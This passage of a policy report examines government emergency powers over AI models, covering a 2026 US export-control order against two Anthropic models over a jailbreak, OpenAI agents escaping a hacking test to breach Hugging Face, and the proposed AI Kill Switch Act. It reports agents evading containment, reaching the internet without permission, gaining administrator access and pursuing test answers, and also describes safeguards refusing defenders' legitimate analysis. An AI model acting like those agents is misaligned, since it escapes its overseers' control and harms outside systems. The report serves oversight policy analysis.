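A duty to report is therefore worth having even if the recipient cannot stop a model, mainly because it helps governments hold companies accountable after an incident and prepare for the next. It offers little protection while a dangerous model is in use. California could improve its law by requiring reports of near misses and letting OES ask follow-up questions, without creating a power to shut models down. The state's experience with OpenAI's subpoena suggests that letting OES ask questions would matter as much as requiring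 near-miss reports.

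## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

California's emergency office cannot take a dangerous model offline. The US federal government had no law written for that purpose either, but in June 2026 it used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send or sell to foreigners, to make the AI developer Anthropic shut down its two most capable models. The shutdown came about a day after the government received a warning about the models.

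### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same model, which the company considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with separate AI systems called classifiers that checked its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had thought less than three months earlier that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

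According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had already spent thousands of hours looking for a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. The company said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, but narrower ones were probably unavoidable. On launch day Xander Davies of the British institute posted that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Within hours the team had obtained harmful answers to single questions, and after two more days it could sometimes get the model to take several steps of an attack (SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026)).

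The warning that set off the order seems to have come from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also competes with it. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to give information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reported this to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials. Looking for the flaw may not have been Jassy's idea, since a Politico source cited in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

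On Friday, officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by phone. At 5.21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to a "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). A "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone that night.

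### Two accounts of the same warning

Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the company had a chance to fix the problem first. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration asked Amodei to repair the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Other officials told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to work with them. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and that nobody had mentioned a national security threat before then. The phone calls show that Amodei knew about the complaint before the letter arrived. But Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, which is a poor basis for deciding whether to recall a product.

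They also disagree about how serious the flaw was. Sacks compared what the jailbreak made possible to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic's first statement described a request to read some code and fix its faults, which had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later added that Fable had written code showing how to exploit one of them. The company said every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

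Anthropic ran those comparisons itself, with a great deal of money at stake, but they are still more specific than anything the government has published. They do not fully resolve the government's concern, because a filter that fails on a harmless request might also fail on a dangerous one, and Fable's filter was restricting a more powerful model than the others Anthropic tested. Anthropic replied that it had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique unblocked only requests within that margin. The main factual question in the dispute is whether a variation of the technique could have gone beyond that margin, and neither side has published evidence that settles it.

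It is unclear how officials checked Amazon's claim in the day or so they had. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing office. S&P Global's (2026) account of the hearing mentions no specific test of Amazon's finding. CAISI had helped test advanced models for years, but it had only about 30 staff and had received about $30 million in total since 2024, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

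The government may have had another reason to hurry. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of already using the jailbreak. If the group was using it, a day's delay could have mattered a great deal. But Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Staff at approved organisations, including foreign employees, could use Mythos 5 again, and so could Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Lutnick could change the list of organisations at any time (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first because the government could choose who used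 it, while Fable 5, which had millions of anonymous users, stayed offline.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that praise covered both versions, it is hard to reconcile with the government's decision to take Fable offline while the old safeguards were in place.

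Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that his letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

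### The legal basis

Export rules normally list the goods and technologies that need a licence. With an "is informed" letter, BIS can privately tell one company that it needs a licence for something else. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and has sometimes followed them with a public rule (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026)).

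Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before (Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

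The order is lawful only if export law covers the models, if letting a person use them counts as exporting them, and if the provisions apply to foreigners of every nationality. Lawyers have doubts about all three conditions, especially whether use counts as an export.

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". But people who use Fable 5 only send it text and get text back, while the weights and source code stay on the servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source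 code.

BIS has taken the same view of cloud software. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 it treated remote use as outside the export rules, and the opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that members did not think BIS already had that power.

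The order's worldwide reach is also hard to reconcile with § 744.22, which concerns particular countries. Under the order, a Canadian programmer needed a licence just as a Chinese intelligence officer did. Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June about this and other points (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in § 4817(b)(2) before treating the models as an emerging technology, and if not, what allowed it to skip that process.

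The government's best argument is that the model's answers could themselves be controlled technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that export law defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some tools for cyberattacks may be such items. If Fable explains to a foreigner how to build one, the user has received that information, and on this reading it does not matter that the weights never moved. BIS could then defend the blanket ban as a precaution because, if the safeguards do not work, nobody can tell in advance which conversation will produce a controlled answer.

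The government could also point to distillation, which means training a new model on huge numbers of another model's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way, so it would struggle to argue that access never transfers anything valuable. Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal reasoning but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

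These arguments make the order defensible, though probably not strong. Lutnick's letter controlled the models rather than particular answers, and it did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. The precautionary argument also depends on the safeguards being inadequate, which the two sides dispute. Export law fits the weights much better, because they are the technology itself. But a control on the weights alone would not have changed the public's access, and would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the flaw.

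No court has decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked a federal judge in Washington to set the order aside (NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under export law, and that emergency sanctions law would not have authorized the order either, because Congress had exempted "informational materials" from it. It also cited the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

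Anthropic did not join the case. By 7 July Legion had dropped its claims because the government had lifted the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The department could therefore send another developer the same kind of letter, and the legal argument would start again.

### What export law did to the response

Export law let Commerce go from warning to shutdown in about a day. In the earlier example of the European procedure, which used invented timings, an urgent withdrawal took 16 days. Commerce already had the power to send the letter and, as Kessler told the committee, did not need the State, Defense and Energy departments to sign off as they would for a licence application. That saved time, but it also left out the officials most likely to ask how the order would affect allies or the defence of American networks.

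The law also determined who lost access. Export controls restrict access by nationality, which had little to do with the danger in this case. The order would have let an American criminal keep using the jailbreak but stopped a British hospital from using the model to check its own software. American users lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. If it had been able to check nationality, people in the United States with the right documents could still have exploited the flaw. As worded, the order also seems to have barred the British government's testers, who had spent the week looking for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards.

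BIS also had few remedies. It could require, grant or refuse a licence, but the provisions Lutnick cited contain nothing about repairing a product. The department negotiated a repair by keeping the models offline until it was satisfied. A regulator with a law designed for AI might have ordered the company to patch the models within a week and shut them down only if it missed the deadline.

Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk of foreign military intelligence obtaining the models, but Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details. The government did not publish the letter or its reasons, which made it easy to suspect a grudge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, though Sacks denied that it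 was connected to the earlier dispute. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, a separate decision under different law (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026). A short public statement of what officials had found, and why Anthropic's model was different from others, would have helped people judge whether the order was about safety.

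The shutdown hurt some of the people it was meant to protect, including security teams that had been using the models to find holes in their own systems before attackers did. More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order (PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*). British politicians complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost access overnight. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier acknowledged that such models raise serious cybersecurity concerns but said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. In France, politicians from several parties treated the episode as proof that Europe needed AI systems that the US government could not switch off.

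That reaction could make later warnings harder to handle. American officials may one day need European governments to act against a dangerous model, perhaps one hosted in Europe or built in China. Those governments will be harder to persuade if they suspect that a safety order is really about who controls the technology.

### Whether the order worked

Supporters of the order can point to what the government got in 18 days. Anthropic blocked the technique, let CAISI test the new safeguards, and promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and to notify them when it finds significant jailbreaks. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to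 use, and how easily people can find it. If officials had had such a scale in June, they might have agreed with Anthropic sooner about what Amazon had found.

If Sacks is right that Amodei refused to fix the flaw, the order secured a fix that a request had not. If Anthropic is right that any of several older models could do the same, the government shut down a widely used product for more than two weeks over a flaw that added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Anthropic's fix does not show which account is correct, because a company will fix even a trivial flaw to get its main product back on sale.

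The most serious long-term objection is that developers will become slower to share warnings. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told reporters soon after the shutdown that it might discourage laboratories from being open with the government. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, raised a similar worry in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026). He thought the administration was right to take the risks seriously and that regulating the technology was very hard. But he expected other developers to wonder whether they would get the same letter as soon as someone found a problem in one of their models.

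Anthropic's experience gives them grounds for concern. It had tested Fable 5 with the government before launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release. Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing and ruled out mandatory licensing. Kessler later warned that companies that did not follow this voluntary route now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". But Anthropic received the letter even though, by its own account, it had cooperated in much the way the government wanted.

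So far, there is little evidence that companies have become more secretive, and the public record from the following weeks suggests the opposite. Anthropic promised to share more. OpenAI showed its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government and limited the launch to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government choosing his customers (CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

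This evidence is weak because companies announce their cooperation but not the flaws they keep to themselves. It also concerns early access to new models, while the warnings most at risk are engineers' reports of problems in models already on sale. Measuring the effect would require comparing how many such reports the government received before and after June, and no public count seems to exist.

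The order may encourage companies to test their competitors' models more thoroughly and report what they find, because Amazon's report got a rival's best product taken off the market within two days. More testing would be useful, but some companies may exaggerate their findings. The government can benefit from these reports only if it has enough testers to check them quickly, and Rasser, who works at a Washington policy group, argues that it does not. He wants Congress to create both a proper evaluator and a narrow emergency power, since either would be of limited use alone. Under his proposal, officials would have 72 hours to check a claim like Amazon's. A narrow jailbreak would lead to a patch and closer monitoring, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order.

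## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and the proposed US shutdown law

In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's models offline about a day after receiving a warning. But when AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI's hacking test broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, the government heard about it only after Hugging Face had stopped them. OpenAI believes the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

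### What each company knew

OpenAI's staff had the earliest warnings. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was trading messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the company's research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity disabled a piece of software that the test environment relied on. The next day responders found signs that someone had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline and closed the security gaps they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents reached the internet by another route.

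OpenAI had the authority, capacity and time to act on the alert of 27 June, which came 14 days before the intrusion began. It had found the cause, needed nobody's permission to stop the test, and later stopped it within about a day of a similar alert. Its staff seem to have misjudged the danger, a more understandable mistake in a test that asks agents to behave like hackers. The leaders responsible for incident response also did not yet know that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

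Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI tools that sift its security logs, and removed the agents from its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but the company did not know which model the system used. When staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own servers, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

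OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, another internal alert led its investigators to stolen Hugging Face credentials. When the companies compared evidence on 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended, they realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

No government body ordered OpenAI to stop the hacking test or shut down the models involved. OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible. On 25 July the company stopped training and running the model at the centre of the incident, along with models derived from it, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

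### Who in Washington knew, and what they could order

Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) says that people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agent's activity only after the FBI had received a report. The FBI declined to comment when asked about it for Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026). By 23 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to a White House official cited in CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. OpenAI said it had contacted other authorities, but Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* does not identify them. It is unclear whether either company directly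 told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Department of Homeland Security agency that helps defend federal networks and critical infrastructure.

None of these recipients had an obvious way to make OpenAI stop. The FBI could investigate a crime and, with a judge's approval, seize evidence, but it could not order a company to stop training a model. Kratsios could advise the president. CISA could issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies, as it had in June on fixing software flaws, but not to AI developers. The Commerce Department could have sent another export-control letter, but OpenAI had never offered the research model to the public, so this would mainly have kept the company's foreign employees away from it.

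Another possibility was to prosecute OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why nobody was doing so and compared the incident to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread out of control across the early internet. But the law's main offences require someone to access a computer intentionally without permission. Morris released his program on purpose, whereas OpenAI says it never meant its agents to leave the test. Even a successful prosecution would have come long after the agents had stopped.

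Congress was no better informed. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee were still asking OpenAI for a briefing, according to a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). The letter's footnotes cite news articles and OpenAI's blog.

On 25 September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties about unexpected activity by its models. Newspapers reported that those affected by its other tests included the US Commerce and Education departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*.

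### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The incident brought the bill attention, but the text is date-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the intrusion public, so the incident probably did not shape its wording.

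The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such systems, offer them to third parties and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. Companies that operate or provide systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, would update these definitions within 90 days of the law's passage and every year after that.

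Companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. CISA would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of measures:

- slow the system, limit access to it or reduce its computing power;
- disable or restrict a particular capability;
- suspend the system;
- shut it down;
- move operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

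A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The bill lists four kinds: interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down; unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage; the system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples of loss of control include the system changing safety restrictions without authorisation and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

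If the Secretary determines that such an incident "has occurred", the Secretary may order the company to take action proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA must then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site, and the Secretary must report to Congress.

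The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington. These provisions give a company considerably more protection than Anthropic got in June.

Fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, after notice and a hearing. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a year of defiance could cost

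$$\frac{\$20\text{ million} \times 365}{\$20\text{ billion}} = 36.5\%$$

of that revenue. The threat is much more serious than California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

The bill is weaker as a response to early warnings. CISA could require companies to prepare measures for a "credible risk" of an incident, but the Secretary could issue an order only after an incident had happened. If engineers reported the pathogen flaw from the opening example before anyone used it, the Secretary would probably have no power to take the model offline. A user's attack with the resulting pathogen might count as an incident only after it had killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage.

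### Whether it would have covered the July intrusion

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out two possible gaps in the bill. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers companies that offer their systems to third parties, but the July intrusion began in an internal test with an unreleased model.

| Condition in the bill | Facts in July | Met? |
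|---|---|---|
| More than $100 million of computing | The research model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells | Probably |
| Company offers the technology and earned $500 million from it last year | OpenAI sold other large models, but not this one | Probably, if its models count together |
| One of four kinds of incident | Agents evaded controls while trying to solve the test | Arguably, as a loss of control |
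| Outside structured testing | The agents left the test environment but were still working on the test | Doubtful |

The gap for unreleased models is the smaller problem. The bill refers to a company that makes "such technology" available and earns money from it, and it makes more sense to read that phrase as covering all the company's large models together. OpenAI could argue that it means only the particular model involved in an incident, but then even a widely used new model would escape the law, because a model released this year earned nothing last year. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, took part in the intrusion, although with fewer safeguards than the version on sale. If a court still read the definition narrowly, CISA could change it by rule.

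The testing exclusion is harder to overcome. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the definition of loss of control repeats the exclusion. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill specifies that it takes place in a controlled environment. A government lawyer could argue that the test stopped being controlled once the agents reached the internet, and that Hugging Face had never agreed to take part. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define or limit to controlled environments. They could add that the agents were working on their assigned task throughout.

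The same fact might defeat the claim that OpenAI lost control. In September the company said the models had used "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". If OpenAI set the goal and only the methods were unauthorised, the agents may not have pursued an unintended goal. The bill's example of a system that changes safety restrictions without permission supports the claim, since these agents gained administrator access and got round the controls meant to contain them.

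As worded, the bill would probably not cover the intrusion, mainly because of its testing exclusion. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that CISA would decide which incidents the bill covers, but the text lets the agency redefine only the companies and the technology. Congress would therefore have to fix the exclusion. It could limit the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment, so that companies could still provoke dangerous behaviour there without reporting every result.

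### What an order could have added

Even with that change, the government would have learned which company to order too late to stop much. The intrusion had no known link to OpenAI until 20 July, when OpenAI was already ending the test. The reporting deadline would not have helped either if it had run from 20 July, because OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. If the June alert had counted as an incident, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the intrusion.

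An order could still have made a difference during the cleanup. After identifying its role, OpenAI took five days to stop all training and use of the main research model, and nine days to find the last active version in that model's family. An order on 21 July could have required an immediate halt, with CISA checking for remaining copies. The bill's list of actions does not mention training, though "shut down" could be read to include it. The government might also have had some say over when OpenAI could resume using the models, which the company decided itself.

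The requirement to maintain a shutdown capability may be more useful than the power to issue orders, because a developer that knew where every copy of its model was running and could stop them all at once would not need to wait for CISA to order a shutdown.

### CISA's staff and access

CISA would have to write the rules, receive the reports, judge whether an incident had occurred and check that companies obeyed. The bill provides no money for this work. It gives the agency 90 days to write its main rules and 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. The 90-day deadline looks optimistic. Congress ordered an incident-reporting rule in a 2022 law on critical infrastructure, and CISA was still finalising it in September 2026, according to Geller (2026), *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*.

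The agency had also lost more than a third of its workforce by the end of 2025, and the administration's 2026 budget proposed cutting 1,083 of the agency's 3,732 positions, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. In June 2026 Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said CISA probably needed about 600 more employees and might take a year to hire them. In September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearance.

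By 25 November CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to add more than 400 others in the coming months, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. That would meet Mullin's estimate if nobody else left. But senators had heard six days earlier that CISA was still nearly 1,000 employees below its January 2025 level, so the planned hires would not return it to that level.

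CISA's budget is also uncertain. The administration's proposal for 2027 would cut $385 million and about 867 positions, according to MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion, some $77 million more than in 2026, including over $60 million for hiring. Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead the agency, told senators he would assess its needs before asking for more. He argued that extra spending does not always make systems more secure. That is fair, but it will be hard for the agency to take on a new regulatory job without more people.

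CISA's staff know how to investigate break-ins, which would have been useful in July, but deciding whether a model is hiding its abilities or has escaped its developer's control requires different expertise. CAISI, the Commerce Department's small testing office, has some, but the bill only requires the Secretary to consult Commerce. A separate House bill, the BRIDGE AI Act, would set up a pilot programme to bring outside AI specialists into CISA, according to ExecutiveGov.

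The agency would have subpoena and investigation powers, and it could inspect a company after an order. Unlike the European AI Office, it would have no clear right to test a model before an incident, so it would depend heavily on the developer's report to decide whether an emergency had happened. In July, the developer took a week to realise that its agents were involved.

### Objections to the bill

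Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that officials were "very unlikely" to be able to use the bill immediately against cyber intrusions. The July timeline supports him, since Hugging Face had ended the attack before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. His objection applies less to the shutdown capability, which companies could use without waiting for an order.

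Thierer also fears that officials would misuse the power. A proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed after 2010, partly because critics thought central control could threaten free speech and create a single point of failure. He sees a similar danger in letting the government switch off an information technology. H.R. 9917 limits this danger somewhat by requiring that a listed incident has occurred and that the response is proportionate, and by allowing Congress and the courts to review it. But loss of control, one of the listed incidents, is a broad category, and a company could stay offline for days while the Secretary reviewed the department's own decision.

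Lieu and Moran say the federal government needs "clear authority and process" for shutting down dangerous systems. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), they justify the bill by pointing to the potential for catastrophic harm as companies deploy more autonomous systems. The June order gives this argument some support, because officials may stretch an unsuitable law when they have no better one. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, added that no current law guarantees that developers can shut their systems down.

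Thierer expects a federal standard to become a "false baseline of safety" that companies meet without trying to do better. That could happen if CISA wrote a weak rule, but OpenAI failed to act on its own alerts in July, when it was under no such rule. He also warns that American companies would bear costs that their Chinese rivals avoid. When Moran introduced the bill, he responded to the general worry about innovation by saying that AI should keep advancing but people must remain able to control it. The bill's thresholds would spare small developers but would not resolve Thierer's concern about foreign competition. An American order also could not remove a model like GLM-5.2 from the computers of everyone who had downloaded it.

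The date on the draft makes it unlikely that the bill was a "knee-jerk reaction" to one incident, a concern Reason reported. A bill written with the intrusion in mind would probably have dealt more carefully with agents that escape from a test.

### Other federal routes

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to develop a voluntary testing framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk. This testing is aimed at models that developers plan to share with outside users, so it would probably have missed a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

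The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed that each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. An auditor might have noticed OpenAI's unanswered alerts, but the accord gives the government no legal power to act on an auditor's findings.

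The American AI Security Act would make testing compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before releasing a powerful model or a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. A dangerous model could therefore be released because the NSA had too few testers to finish on time. If the NSA found the pathogen flaw, the bill would allow it to be addressed before the public could use the model, but the bill would not cover an intrusion during earlier internal testing.

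The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, covers transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in those areas. Trahan has proposed a version that would override only weaker state laws. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. With broader reporting, the government could learn of escapes during testing, depending on how the new text defines an incident.

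| Route | What it gives the government | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Access to models that developers volunteer | Signed in June |
| White House accord | Company promises, with no legal force | Signed in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Reports, and shutdown orders after an incident | In a House committee |
| American AI Security Act | Compulsory testing and a say over release | In House committees |
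| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports, disclosure and audits | Trahan is revising it |

Lieu wants Congress to pass H.R. 9917 before its term ends on 3 January 2027. If it does not, he and Moran will have to reintroduce the bill. They should then be in a stronger position, because Democrats won both chambers in November and chose Lieu for the fourth-highest post in their House leadership. Reintroducing the bill would also give them time to rewrite the testing exclusion.

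## The United Kingdom: AI testing, legal powers and crisis planning

The AI Kill Switch Act would give shutdown powers to an agency with few AI specialists. Britain has such specialists at a government institute that tests advanced models, but ministers have little legal power to act on the institute's findings.

### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it in 2025 and added a team on criminal misuse, according to the UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. That year it had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million, far more than CAISI, its American counterpart.

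AISI is part of a government department and has no statutory powers of its own. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* notes that developers let it test their models voluntarily. AISI can receive information and give advice, but it cannot order a company to provide a model or change one.

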